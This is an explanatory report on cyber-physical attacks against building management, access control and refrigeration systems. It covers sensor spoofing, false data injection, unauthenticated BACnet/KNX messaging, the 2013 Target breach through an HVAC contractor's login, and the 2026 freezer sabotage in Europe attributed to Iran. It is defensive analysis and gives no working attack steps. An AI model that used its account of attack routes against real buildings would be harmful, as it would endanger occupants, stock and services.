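# Attacks on AI-run building and physical security systems through their sensors and networks

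## How a building senses, decides and acts

A building management system (BMS), also called a building automation system, is the set of computers and controllers that run a building's heating, ventilation and lighting, and often its doors and alarms. It is a kind of operational technology (OT), meaning computing that controls physical equipment, unlike the office IT that handles documents and payments. A BMS acts only on the readings and messages it receives, so anyone who can change them can change what the building does.

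This section uses the example of a six-storey office block with a meeting room on the fourth floor and a locked server room down the corridor.

### From a thermostat to a valve

In this example, the thermostat on a meeting-room wall acts as a temperature sensor. At eight on a winter morning, it measures 19 °C and sends that reading along a cable to a controller, the device or program that turns sensor readings into commands for equipment. This controller is a small box above the ceiling tiles. Its set point, the value it is set to maintain, is 21 °C. Because the room is two degrees too cold, the controller sends a command to an actuator, the part that moves something. Here the actuator is a motor that opens a valve, letting more hot water through a coil in the air duct. As the room warms, the thermostat sends a higher reading and the valve starts to close. Engineers call this a closed loop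 because what the equipment does changes the next reading.

How far the valve opens is arithmetic. A common scheme, proportional-integral control, works like this:

valve opening = P × (shortfall now) + I × (shortfall added up over time)

The shortfall is the set point minus the reading, and the installer chooses the constants P and I. If P is 20% per degree, a shortfall of two degrees opens the valve 40% at once, and the I term keeps opening it further for as long as the room stays cold. If the sensor reads two degrees low, for whatever reason, the controller still works as designed and adds heat until the reading settles at the 21 °C set point. Every screen then shows 21 °C while the room is at 23 °C.

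Li, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of Cyber-Physical Security for Building Automation Systems*, follow a European standard in dividing a BMS into three levels. The field level contains the sensors and actuators. The automation level contains the controllers for the main plant (air handlers, chillers, boilers) and the network that connects them. Above that, the management level contains the server and the operators' workstations. In the office block, the supervisory software on that server stores the schedule, say 21 °C from seven in the morning and 17 °C at night. It also logs readings, raises alarms, and shows the facilities manager a floor plan with the meeting room as a coloured square.

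Control loops can also affect one another. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, describes nested loops in which a quantity from one loop determines the set point of another. The meeting room's controller may send a request for heat to the boiler's controller, which raises the water temperature when enough rooms send the same request. A false reading in one room therefore has little effect on the boiler, but false readings in a few hundred rooms at once would change the water temperature. *Challenges in Federal Facility Control System Cyber Security* (2023), a National Academies white paper on US government buildings, puts the number of sensors in a large commercial building at possibly tens of thousands.

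### From a badge or a face to a lock

The server room has an access control system, made up of the readers, databases and locks that determine who can go through a door. The Security Industry Association (2024), a US trade body, lists the components at a basic door as a credential such as a badge, a reader, a lock, a switch that registers whether the door is open, a device that lets people out, and a controller.

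When someone holds a badge to a door's reader, the reader powers the chip in the badge, reads its data and passes the data to the door's controller. The controller checks the data against a database of people and their privileges. If the person may enter, the controller sends the command that releases the lock. It logs the attempt either way.

Designs differ on where the decision happens. In NIST's example, a central server approves the credential and a panel near the door passes the command on. In the US government's primer *Physical Access Control Systems 101*, the panel makes the decision. If the network fails, a panel with its own copy of the list of approved credentials can still open doors.

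These steps check only the badge, so a thief carrying it would get the same result. The same primer therefore ties the number of checks to the risk of the area. It calls for a badge alone in a lobby, two kinds of evidence in a restricted area, and a badge, a PIN and a fingerprint or iris scan in the most sensitive rooms.

Suppose the owner puts a face reader on the server room. A camera takes a picture, a trained model turns it into a list of numbers (a template), and software compares that template with the ones stored when staff enrolled. Two pictures of the same person almost never give identical numbers, so the software accepts any pair whose similarity is above a threshold that someone has to choose. A looser threshold lets in more strangers, and a stricter one turns away more staff. After a match, the rest of the process is the same as with the badge.

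Cameras and door alarms mostly work without any actuator. When someone forces the server-room door, the door switch sends an event, and a guard reads "door forced open" on a screen, checks the camera feed and goes to the door. NIST still counts this as operational technology (OT), with the guard taking the place of an actuator such as a valve motor.

### What "AI-driven" covers

The face reader is one of the things vendors mean by "AI-driven", but its model only recognises faces, and a person wrote the rule about who may enter. Other learned perception works the same way, such as software that counts the people in a room or picks out a climber on a fence from hours of video. The equipment downstream treats its output like any other reading. If the people counter in the meeting room reports zero, the ventilation drops to its minimum even if people are sitting there.

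Building control has long relied on rule-based automation, meaning thresholds and schedules that a person wrote and can read, such as "21 °C from seven o'clock". In an article on potential energy savings, the US Department of Energy described building controls as still dominated by "hand-crafted" or rule-based methods. It added that in 2012 up to 60% of US commercial floor space had no BMS running its heating, cooling or lighting. That picture is old, and learned control has presumably gained ground since.

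A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error. In the office block, it might train on two years of logged temperatures, weather and energy use, or on a simulated copy of the building. Every 15 minutes, it would pick the water temperature and room set points that its model predicts will keep people comfortable for the least energy. It would probably only send new set points to the old box above the ceiling, which would still control the valve. The facilities manager can read the schedule to see why the heating came on at seven, but cannot check a trained model this way because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers.

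Some building operators use language models, the technology behind chatbots, as assistants. A manager types "why is the fourth floor cold?", and the assistant searches logs, alarms and manuals and writes an answer. A read-only assistant cannot move a valve, though a wrong answer may lead a person to move one. An assistant that can change set points is a learned controller like any other, except that its inputs include whatever text it reads.

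### Contractors, clouds and old protocols

Few owners run all this alone. The firm that services the chillers wants to see the chillers without driving out, and the firm that sells the energy software wants the data on its own servers. Building systems had already begun to move onto shared networks two decades ago. Holmberg (2003), an engineer at NIST, reported in the *ASHRAE Journal* that for at least one large vendor half of all new installations shared wiring with the owner's office network. Li and colleagues add that some subsystems have their own direct line to the internet so that the vendor can support them, and that vendors, clients and field engineers often share the same login. (A heating and refrigeration contractor's stolen login was the way into the US retailer Target in 2013.)

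Manufacturers increasingly sell cloud services that need remote access to work properly, and IT staff rarely take part when a building system is first set up, according to *A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation* (Marek, Oberli and colleagues, 2025). Systems that control doors have been slower to move to the cloud. US government agencies have traditionally kept theirs on their own premises, according to the *Physical Access Control Systems (PACS) Customer Ordering Guide* (2025) from GSA, which buys and manages property for the government.

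Devices on all these links exchange messages in a protocol, a shared format that lets one maker's thermostat work with another's boiler. BACnet, which dates from 1995, is the most common protocol in large buildings, with an estimated 60% of the market according to *On Building Automation System Security*, a 2025 survey by Morales-Gonzalez, Harper and colleagues. KNX, from 1999, is widespread in Europe. For most of their history both ran without authentication, so a device could not check who had sent it a message. A message changing the meeting room's set point to 17 °C had the same effect whether it came from the server or from a stranger's laptop on the same cable.

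When engineers designed these systems, they had some reason to rely on physical isolation, because the cable ended inside the building. Li and colleagues point out that it also lacked the convenient wall sockets of an office network, so a stranger had little chance of plugging in. Holmberg's *BACnet Wide Area Network Security Threat Assessment* (2003) still described most building systems as offline and "secure due to isolation", though some had a forgotten modem. KNX also relied on isolation. The KNX Association's *KNX Secure Position Paper* tells installers to keep unauthorised people away from cables and devices, and warns that the version of KNX for computer networks was never meant for use over the internet.

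An optional clause of the BACnet standard provided for authentication and encryption, but in July 2003 Holmberg found no available implementation of it. The clause did not specify how devices should get their secret keys, and it was complicated enough that vendors who wanted protection used other methods, usually encrypting traffic between buildings' firewalls. Messages inside each building were still sent without that protection.

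Hardware was another obstacle. Granzer, Kastner and colleagues (2006) explain in *Security in Networked Building Automation Systems* that office IT security methods do not transfer easily to small field devices, which have little memory or processing power and a slow network. An installation may also contain thousands of these devices, too many for someone to enter a new key into each by hand. Granzer and colleagues found that KNX had a simple password scheme for configuring devices but no protection for ordinary messages such as sensor values. Secure versions of both protocols now exist, but Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues still describe the insecure ones as prevalent in real buildings.

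They are prevalent because buildings keep equipment for a long time. NIST puts the typical life of OT components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, against three to five for office IT. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, gives a median of 15 years for electronic controls and 23 for a large centrifugal chiller, but warns that these figures come from a limited survey in 1978. PNNL's *How does FEDS infer the remaining life of a piece of equipment?*, a note on a US national laboratory's energy model, gives a boiler 40 years. On these estimates, a boiler outlasts two sets of electronic controls, and whoever replaces the controls has to fit them to the old boiler and to the existing wiring and neighbouring devices.

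Cost also discourages upgrades. NLR's *Considerations to Achieve a Sustainable US Commercial Building Stock*, from another US government laboratory, attributes high upgrade costs partly to the specialised labour that newer systems need, and gives the example of a project that costs $780,000 in Dallas and could cost more than $1.8 million in New York. An owner whose heating works has little reason to pay that. Owners often upgrade only when something breaks and the part is no longer available. A Siemens manager told ACHR News, a trade paper, that controllers can last a long time but that matching replacements may not be available as manufacturers change their products.

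### How a building comes to do the wrong thing

An attacker could make the 21 °C meeting room cold in three ways. First, they could alter the conditions at the sensor, for instance by putting a warm lamp under the thermostat. The thermostat would correctly measure the air around it, the message would be genuine and the controller would follow its rule, so a search of the network would find nothing. Second, they could alter the message on the network, so that the sensor measures 19 °C but the controller receives 25 °C. Researchers call this false data injection when the altered message is a sensor reading, and they have studied it a good deal in the laboratory. Delaying or blocking the message is the same kind of attack. Third, they could change the controller's settings, lowering the set point to 15 °C, which would leave every reading accurate and every message intact.

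An attacker can target the server-room door in the same ways. They can show the reader a borrowed badge or a copy of a face, tamper with the messages between the reader and the controller, or get a name added to the database and then enter with a badge the system accepts as valid. Changing the physical conditions a sensor detects usually requires someone on site, while the other routes require access to the network or an account, which may be possible from another country and for many buildings at once. This is why remote access and shared logins matter.

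The same route can lead to different results, which also need to be separated. One is a wrong action, such as a valve closing when it should open or a lock releasing for a stranger. Another is loss of service, in which the equipment stops or nobody can command it. Loss of service can also be serious. Granzer and colleagues compare the cost of a company-wide attack on the lighting to that of an attack on the company's web server, and a server room without cooling would be worse than either.

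The remaining one is loss of view, in which operators cannot see what the equipment is doing or see false information about it. A frozen screen is the obvious case. False information is harder to notice, and NIST says attackers can use it to hide changes they have already made or to get operators to do something harmful. In the second case, an operator responding sensibly to what the screen shows might shut down a working chiller without any controller malfunctioning.

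Loss of view also makes the other results last longer. A wrong temperature in an occupied meeting room is soon corrected, whatever the screen shows, because someone there will call the facilities manager. Nobody is in the server room at three in the morning, so only its sensors can detect a wrong temperature there.

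## The Target breach and access through contractors

In November 2013, thieves used a heating and refrigeration contractor's login to enter the network of Target, then the third-largest retailer in the United States. Over the next few weeks, they copied about 40 million payment card numbers from its cash registers. They also took names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses belonging to up to 70 million people. The thieves did not get in through the air conditioning, as is often said, so the case shows less about attacks on building systems than that account suggests.

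The most detailed official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the committee's majority staff wrote three months after the theft became public. The staff relied on press reports and published analyses, largely those of the independent reporter Brian Krebs and of Bloomberg Businessweek, and did no forensic work of their own. Where they agree with Krebs, they are mostly repeating him.

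### From a contractor's inbox to the cash registers

Target announced the theft on 19 December 2013, a day after Krebs broke the story. At the end of January it added that the intruder had used a vendor's stolen credentials, but Carrier Management (2014) reported that a spokeswoman would not name the vendor or describe the credentials. A week later KrebsOnSecurity (2014), citing unnamed sources close to the investigation, identified the vendor as Fazio Mechanical Services of Sharpsburg, Pennsylvania. A follow-up on KrebsOnSecurity (2014), also citing unnamed sources, reported that thieves had stolen the Target login by sending Fazio's staff emails carrying malware, in an attack that began at least two months before they started taking card data.

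Target later confirmed part of this. Its chief financial officer, John Mulligan (2014), told senators in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* that the intruders appeared to have entered on 12 November (Krebs's sources had said the 15th). He said Target believed that they had first obtained the credentials of a heating and air-conditioning vendor, which gave them access to "the outermost portion of our network". He did not name Fazio, but Fazio's president had already confirmed a visit from the Secret Service, and the company called itself a victim of the same attack. The evidence for the emails is weaker because it comes only from Krebs's sources. Two of those sources also named the malware, but Krebs could not confirm it.

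The largest gap is how the thieves got from the edge of the network to the registers. Mulligan said that Target was still investigating it. When 47 states and the District of Columbia settled with the company three years later, the Connecticut Attorney General's *Conn. Leads $18.5M Settlement with Target Corporation over 2013 Data Breach* (2017) said only that the attackers had used the credentials to exploit weaknesses in Target's system. A former member of Target's security team speculated to Krebs that the vendors' billing system was connected to the internal network because Target's administrators logged in to it from inside. Krebs and the security firm Dell SecureWorks suspected that the attackers had used a default account in IT management software.

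Investigators told Krebs that the thieves tested their malware on a small number of registers between 15 and 28 November and had it on most of Target's registers two days later. The malware copied card details from the magnetic strip before Target's system encrypted them. The thieves collected the data on a server inside Target and, according to the analyses the committee staff used, began sending it out on 2 December. They sent it during shop hours, presumably to hide it among ordinary traffic. On 12 December the Justice Department told Target about suspicious activity on cards used in its stores, and three days later Target removed the malware from nearly all its US registers.

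The figure of 110 million victims comes from adding the 40 million cards to the 70 million personal records. Mulligan testified that at least 12 million people were in both groups, so the total was at most 98 million by Target's own numbers. The states counted more than 41 million card accounts and contact details for more than 60 million customers.

### Where Target could have stopped it

The "kill chain" in the Senate Commerce Committee title is a method that researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin introduced in 2011. It divides an intrusion into seven steps, from research on the victim to the final theft. The intruder has to complete every step, so the defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. The staff found something Target or Fazio could have done at nearly every step, though some of the suggestions are much better than others.

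The staff's weakest suggestion was that Target could have hindered the thieves' research by publishing less. Target's public web pages for suppliers held instructions and files for heating and refrigeration firms, and Krebs showed that hidden data in one file revealed details of Target's internal network. Publishing less would have done little to protect Fazio if, as Krebs thought likely, the thieves sent their emails widely and noticed only afterwards that one of their victims worked for Target. It might still have slowed them down later, when they needed to find their way around the network.

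Detection failed at Fazio. Investigators told Krebs that the firm relied mainly on the free version of a malware scanner, which scans only on demand and has a licence that forbids company use. Fazio said that its security was "in full compliance with industry practices", and both accounts could be true of a small contractor. Krebs's source on Target's vendor management doubted that Target had ever made even a basic security assessment of firms like Fazio.

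The same source said that Target asked for a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code, only from vendors with access to confidential information. Payment card rules required a second proof for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system that Fazio probably used was not part of one. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, partly defended Target. She told Krebs that the company did not need the stricter login for everyone if it believed it had properly separated the vendor pages from its payment network. That separation failed, however, so the password alone was not enough protection.

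The committee staff could only infer this from the outcome, but a test of Target's network gave stronger evidence. Target hired Verizon to run the test days after the breach, and KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained the results. From the core network, the testers could communicate directly with registers and servers in the stores, and they found "no controls limiting their access to any system". They once reached checkout registers through a deli scale in a different store. Within a week they had also cracked 86% of about 547,000 passwords. In a separate test in February 2014, testers starting from the internet could not take control of any machine. Target had been repairing its security for weeks by then, so this result may overstate how strong its external defences were in November. Target would neither confirm nor deny that the documents were authentic.

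The staff suggested that Target could have allowed only approved programs to run on its registers, and Target sped up the installation of such a system afterwards. In September 2013, outside assessors had certified that the company complied with the payment card standard, which has about 300 requirements. If Krebs's sources have the dates right, the thieves were stealing Fazio's login around the same time.

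The best-known part of the breach is Target's failure to act on its alarms. *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley, Elgin and colleagues, 2014), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, drew on interviews with more than ten former Target employees and eight people with specific knowledge of the hack. Six months before the hack, Target had begun installing a $1.6 million malware detection tool from the security firm FireEye, and it had specialists in Bangalore monitoring its computers around the clock. On 30 November the thieves installed the software for sending out the card data. FireEye's tool raised an alert, and the specialists in Bangalore passed it to the security centre in Minneapolis, where staff did not react.

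More alerts followed on 2 December. An ordinary antivirus program had flagged the same server around 28 November. According to the Businessweek investigation quoted in Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014), the alerts came before any card data had left the network. The security writer Bruce Schneier concluded that the attack had been preventable and that Target had botched its response. FireEye's tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but according to the Senate Commerce Committee staff, Target's security team had not allowed it to.

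Target's account is slightly different. Mulligan said that the company logged more than a billion events on an average day, that software narrowed these to a few hundred for people to review, and that the reviewers opened dozens of cases. He acknowledged that security staff had received and evaluated some of the intruders' activity. By this account, they misjudged the warning. The committee staff also thought this possible, since the alert had only a generic name and might have looked like a false alarm. Unlike in a loss of view, the operators had accurate information, but they did nothing for 12 days, until the Justice Department contacted the company.

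Target's remaining chance to stop the theft was to block the outgoing traffic. The thieves sent the card data unencrypted to outside servers, at least one of them in Russia. The staff suggested a list of approved destinations, which would have blocked the transfer without anyone having to read an alert. Such a list matters more for buildings than it did for Target, because few building owners have a team monitoring security alerts, as Target did in Bangalore.

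Antivirus software alone was unlikely to stop the breach, because someone had already tested the malware on Scan4You, a paid service that told hackers whether antivirus programs would detect their work. Scan4You's operator, Bondars, received a 14-year sentence in 2018. *Hacker linked to Target data breach gets 14 years in prison* (Los Angeles Times, 2018) reports that he argued Target's own system had detected the breach and people had ignored it.

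### What the contractor's login was for

The air-conditioning version of the story can be traced to the KrebsOnSecurity article that named Fazio. Krebs wrote that it was not clear why Target would have given a firm like Fazio access to its network. He quoted a possible explanation from an unnamed security expert at another large retailer, who said that big chains commonly monitor energy use and temperatures in their stores, and that vendors need to log in remotely to maintain the software. The expert was describing the industry and did not claim to know what Fazio did for Target.

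Fazio answered the next day with a statement, and the blogger Dissent (2014) published the full text of one version in *Statement on Target data breach by HVAC vendor Fazio Mechanical Services*. The company said that it did no remote monitoring or control of heating, cooling or refrigeration for Target. It said that its data connection was "exclusively for electronic billing, contract submission and project management", and that Target was the only customer for which it handled those tasks remotely.

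Speculation continued after the correction. SecurityWeek's *Target HVAC Contractor Says It Was Breached By Hackers* reported Fazio's denial, then quoted security vendor executives on the dangers of putting heating systems on the same network as cash registers. One of them imagined a repairman plugging an infected laptop into the network that held the heating controls.

Fazio's statement is weak evidence on its own because the company had an interest in playing down its access. But a former Target employee independently told Krebs that nearly all of Target's contractors used an outside billing system and a website for contracts and projects, which fits the statement. Target, the states and the committee staff all described the theft without mentioning any interference with heating or refrigeration. The thieves did not manipulate any building controllers, and nothing in the public record suggests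 that they tried.

In 2015, KrebsOnSecurity reported that the thieves had stolen the credentials Fazio's technicians used for a virtual private network, an encrypted connection into Target's network from outside. This suggests access for servicing freezers rather than for billing. However, such a connection could also carry billing, and Krebs did not claim that it reached any refrigeration equipment. Which login the thieves used remains unconfirmed.

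### What it cost

In its annual report for 2016, Target (2017) put its total expenses from the breach at $292 million. Insurance covered $90 million, which left $202 million, or about 0.3% of that year's sales. Litan had estimated in February 2014 that the losses could reach $420 million.

A good part of the money went to banks, which had to replace cards and absorb fraud. Target agreed to reimburse Visa card issuers up to $67 million, according to Reuters' *Target reaches $67 million agreement with Visa over data breach* (2015). In December of that year it agreed to pay a further $39.4 million to settle banks' claims, according to Reuters' *Target to Pay Nearly $40 Million Due to 2013 Data Breach* (2015). Of that sum, $20.25 million was for card issuers in a class action and about $19.1 million was for MasterCard, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Target Settles Bankers’ Data Breach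 Claims* (2015).

Shoppers did less well, with a settlement of $17 million. Orrick's *8th Circuit affirms $17 million class settlement for retailer data breach* (2018), a law firm's note on the appeal ruling, shows that almost $7 million of it was for the lawyers. The states received $18.5 million, which is already included in the $292 million because Target had set the money aside, as the Insurance Journal's *Target to Pay $18.5 Million to Settle States’ Claims* (2017) explains. The states also made Target separate its card data from the rest of its network and require a second proof of identity for certain accounts.

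Target's profit fell by almost half, to $520 million, in the quarter that included the breach. MPR News' *Data breach takes toll on Target profit* (2014) attributes the drop partly to the company's troubled expansion into Canada. The breach accounted for only $17 million of net expenses in that quarter, though the sales lost because of it are harder to separate out.

### From a building contractor to business data, and the other way

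To be useful to the thieves, Fazio needed only weaker security than Target's and an account on a system with some connection to the rest of Target's network. It did not need access to Target's freezers, and a caterer with a billing login might have served just as well. The case does show that attackers can get in through a supplier like this, and that they can go from a building contractor to a company's most valuable data. Target's own testimony supports both points, so they do not depend on Krebs's sources.

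Building contractors are a particular worry because each one has many customers. Fazio's website listed projects for Trader Joe's, Whole Foods and BJ's Wholesale Club, among others. Fazio said it had a remote connection only to Target, which limited the damage. A thief who compromised a firm that logs in to all its customers' controllers would gain access to many buildings at once.

The Target case offers only indirect evidence that attackers could take the reverse path, from an office network to boilers and door locks. The most relevant evidence is Verizon's test, which found that a deli scale shared a network with registers in other stores. If the stores' heating or refrigeration controllers were also on that network, the testers could presumably have reached them and, if the controllers used one of the usual protocols without authentication, commanded them. But Krebs's account of the test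 does not mention these controllers, and Target never said publicly where its own were connected.

Other evidence from the time supports this but adds little. The expert at the other retailer said that large chains monitored store temperatures and energy use centrally, so some link between store equipment and head office was apparently normal. SecurityWeek also cited Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, two researchers at the security firm Qualys, who had found 55,000 heating and cooling systems connected to the internet. Most had basic security flaws, and many had links into corporate networks. The researchers counted exposed systems, however, rather than break-ins.

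It also doesn't mean much that the thieves left the heating alone during a month inside the network, because they could sell card numbers but couldn't make money by turning off the heat. An intruder who wanted a ransom, or simply to cause trouble, might have tampered with it, as some intruders have done with building equipment in other attacks.

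## Attacks that took over building controllers

Few cases of intruders disabling or resetting building equipment are publicly known, and most were small. The exceptions are two attacks on refrigeration in the autumn of 2026. The first reached about 700 sites in France in one night, and the second struck businesses in at least 11 countries three weeks later.

### Lappeenranta, a German office building and Boston

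In late October 2016, two apartment blocks in Lappeenranta, a city in eastern Finland, lost their heating and hot water. Simo Rounela, who ran Valtia, the company managing the buildings, told Finnish reporters that a flood of internet traffic had overwhelmed the controllers. Each time they restarted, the traffic made them restart again, so the heating never got going. The heating came back on 3 November, once the traffic no longer reached the controllers. Finland's communications regulator judged that the heating systems were not the target.

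If the regulator was right, the heating failed as a side effect, and nobody took over the controllers. A heating loop can run entirely inside the building, so internet trouble should have interrupted only remote monitoring. Presumably the heating failed too because the same small computer handled both it and the outside traffic.

The German case was deliberate. In December 2021 Kelly Jackson Higgins of Dark Reading, a security news site, reported that a building automation contractor had lost contact with hundreds of devices in an office building, including light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers. Intruders had wiped about three quarters of the devices and then locked them with the system's own password feature, which is meant to let installers stop strangers from reconfiguring them. Staff had to work the lights from the circuit breakers. Specialists from Limes Security,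 an Austrian firm, recovered the password from one of the locked devices, so the owner didn't have to replace them all. The account comes from Limes, and Higgins named neither the building nor the attackers.

The 2021 attack on Boston Children's Hospital did no damage. In a June 2022 speech, Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that hackers sponsored by the Iranian government had targeted the hospital the previous summer, and that a tip from an intelligence partner had let the FBI warn it in time. Wray did not mention heating or ventilation, but in November 2021 US, British and Australian agencies had jointly warned that Iranian hackers got into the environmental control networks of an American children's hospital that June. Although the agencies did not name the hospital, the dates and attackers match, so it was very probably Boston Children's, which would mean the intrusion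 included building systems. Nobody has reported that the hackers changed a temperature.

### How a fridge comes to be online

A supermarket freezer runs on the same kind of loop as the meeting room in the first section, except that the controller removes heat. Unlike an office heating system, it also has a defrost function. Frost builds up on the cooling coils, so from time to time the controller stops cooling and warms the coils to melt it, which gives every freezer with automatic defrost a legitimate way to heat itself.

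Shops connect these controllers to the internet to comply with the law and to allow remote maintenance. European rules require shops to keep timestamped temperature records and to have an alarm for abnormal rises, as Poireault (2026) explains in *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*. Amir Preminger, chief technology officer of the industrial security company Claroty, told Poireault that his company's researchers found many of these controllers directly on the public internet, though people often assume they are on isolated networks.

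Danfoss, a Danish maker of refrigeration controllers, described two earlier attack campaigns in an October 2025 customer newsletter. One targeted Russian supermarkets at the start of the invasion of Ukraine, and the other hit 40 stores in Israel. Danfoss blamed missing firewalls and unprotected remote connections, according to *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026).

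Preminger told Poireault about a similar attack in 2025 on an Israeli food processor, in which an attacker inside the plant's network manipulated a refrigeration compressor and caused it to defrost. The French government, in its account of the October attack, also listed Israeli refrigeration equipment among the targets of a campaign that an Iranian unit claimed in March and April 2026. It is unclear whether the two accounts overlap, and neither covers how the plant recovered or what it lost.

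### France, 11–12 October 2026

On the night of Sunday 11 October, attackers remotely started the defrost function on fridges and freezers in supermarkets across France, causing them to warm up, as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*. Martin cited a first count from the broadcaster BFMTV of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores.

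That count soon looked low, as the Paris prosecutor's office put the number of victims at around 700 and the finance minister spoke of about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets (James, 2026, *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit*). The fullest official account is *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), from CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team. It was produced by a coordination centre that includes the national cybersecurity agency, the military's cyber command and two intelligence services. It also puts the number of sites at about 700 and lists Casino, Leclerc, Coopérative U, Metro, Carrefour and Intermarché among the victims. Several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and some cooperative food plants had the same problems.

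The attackers set the defrost function to high temperatures. *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), an analysis by DomainTools Investigations, part of a company that sells internet threat data, describes an Intermarché in Gradignan, outside Bordeaux, where a defrost cycle reportedly ran for eight hours and raised the temperature to about 50 °C. *Le Monde* reported that freezer settings at a supermarket near Bordeaux, which may be the same one, went from −22 °C to 150 °C.

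Press reports often confuse the temperature a controller was set to with the temperature the food reached. A setting of 150 °C is a target that the equipment may never come near. Still, CERT-FR attributes large losses of stock to the changed settings, as well as the start of a fire in at least 15 cases, or about 2% of the sites. The fires made the attack more serious than spoiled food alone, since some of the shops were presumably empty at that hour.

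Some stores threw away all their perishable stock, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026). Cluley's *Iranian hackers turned up the heat on French supermarket freezers, says France* (2026) puts the damage at tens of millions of euros. There is no published breakdown to check that against, but a total of €20 million to €90 million would average roughly €30,000 to €130,000 for each of the 700 sites, which seems plausible for a supermarket that emptied its freezers.

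Recovery took days in some places. Dominique Schelcher, the chief executive of Coopérative U, said his teams were working with refrigeration specialists to restore refrigeration. On 14 October, Poireault wrote that many supermarkets were still struggling with their stock.

At first the affected equipment seemed to come from Danfoss alone. Within two days it was clear that the attackers had also reached controllers from Dixell, an Italian brand owned by the American company Copeland, including those at a Leclerc supermarket in the Tarn region. A single faulty product therefore cannot explain the attack. Both manufacturers later said that most of the devices were discontinued models that no longer received security updates. Building equipment stays in service so long that a shop could easily be running such a controller without anyone there knowing its age.

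### The rest of Europe, 1–2 November

A second wave of attacks hit stores elsewhere three weeks later, again on a Sunday night. Martin counted more than 50 affected stores in Belgium, over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and what retailers called a "limited number" in Sweden. A day later, *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return* (Kovacs, 2026) put the total at more than 100. DomainTools Investigations adds Portugal, Italy, Finland, Germany and Romania to the affected countries, and James mentions a butcher in Athens. The second wave covered many more countries than the first but, by the published counts, far fewer stores.

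Retailers told Martin that the attackers had set their freezers to 50 °C. "Heat is blowing into the freezers. Everything is ruined," said Rickard Nilsson, who manages a supermarket in southern Sweden. His staff could not change the temperatures back. The incident combined two results from the first section, a wrong action and a loss of control, and the loss of control made the wrong action much worse.

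The amount of food that survived seems to have depended on how quickly someone could regain control. The Athens butcher found a unit set to 150 °C, but a technician regained control in about two hours and the meat was unharmed. Staff disconnected the units from the Wi-Fi. In Belgium, the installation company Sabcobel began sending out technicians at 1 a.m. Its chief executive, Stephan Moelans, knew of around 20 affected units among the hundreds the company manages, and said they needed physical modifications as well as new software. A firm with its own technicians can manage 20 units, but the 700 French sites must have been competing for the same few specialists on the same Monday morning.

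The reported damage in Britain was minor. Xinhua's *British food supply chain businesses affected by cyberattack* (2026), which relays BBC reporting, describes three members of a trade association for independent meat suppliers. Two found their refrigerators defrosting unexpectedly, and a third found units at up to 100 °C (possibly a setting rather than a temperature). The affected units were empty, so nobody lost any food. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, knew of "a couple of instances" in Britain.

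Luck played a part in that, and preparation may have too. British supermarkets had diverted IT staff to fix a security flaw found in late October, Ingham (2026) reported in *Tens of thousands of UK fridges secured from hackers in secret drive*. It is unclear how much they had finished by 2 November. Still, the British victims that came forward were meat firms rather than the big chains, as one would expect if warnings reach companies with IT departments first. CERT-FR had published an alert naming the affected product lines on 12 October, but three weeks later stores in other countries still had controllers from the same manufacturers exposed to the internet.

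### The French blood service

The most alarming target of the November wave was the Établissement français du sang (EFS), France's national blood service, which keeps plasma and samples in cold rooms. It lost nothing. On 3 November, EFS (2026) announced that an incident at a supplier of refrigeration equipment had affected the supervision and control of cold rooms at three of its sites. Someone had raised the temperature and defrost thresholds to very high values. *Le Canard enchaîné*, the weekly that broke the story, reported that the setting had gone from −30 °C to 110 °C. Imperatrice (2026) points out in *Après les supermarchés, une cyberattaque menace les réserves de plasma* that the rooms did not necessarily reach that temperature.

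EFS credits its own monitoring and alarm systems with catching the change quickly. James, citing the Anadolu news agency, adds that a technician noticed the rising temperatures overnight. Staff regained control of the equipment at some sites and, at others, shut it down and moved the plasma to different cold rooms. EFS reported no loss of blood products and no effect on patients.

This is the service's own account, and it had good reason to sound reassuring. But Martin, who followed the case in *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration* (2026), found nothing that contradicted it, and the sequence makes sense. The supplier's system controlled the cold rooms, but a separate system monitored them, and the attackers did not get into that one. Unlike a village butcher, EFS also had other cold rooms where it could move the plasma.

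EFS says that nobody targeted it directly and that the attack came through the supplier. As at Target, the attackers got in through a contractor, but this time the contractor's access did lead to the cooling. An attack like this can also hit both a hospital supplier and a grocer because they bought the same kind of service.

### Who did it

On 9 November France formally blamed Iran for the October attack. CERT-FR says that Iran's Revolutionary Guards ordered it and that their cyber unit, Shahid Kaveh, carried it out. The unit is better known as CyberAv3ngers, one of the names it has used to claim attacks on industrial equipment in Israel and the United States. The Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation against the head of the unit and two deputies and requested international arrest warrants. France also summoned the Iranian ambassador. Iran routinely denies such operations and had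 not responded by that evening, according to Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*.

The published evidence has four parts, and they differ a good deal in strength:

- The machines behind the fridge attack were also scouting other industrial equipment in the same period, with techniques that France associates with Shahid Kaveh since at least April 2026. This is the best of the four, though outsiders cannot check it.
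- The attackers searched for targets with a tool that the group habitually uses. Other people can use the same tool.
- A propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack from 13 October. By then it was all over the French news.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi in the attackers' infrastructure. An impostor could have left them, although it would be an odd amount of trouble to go to.

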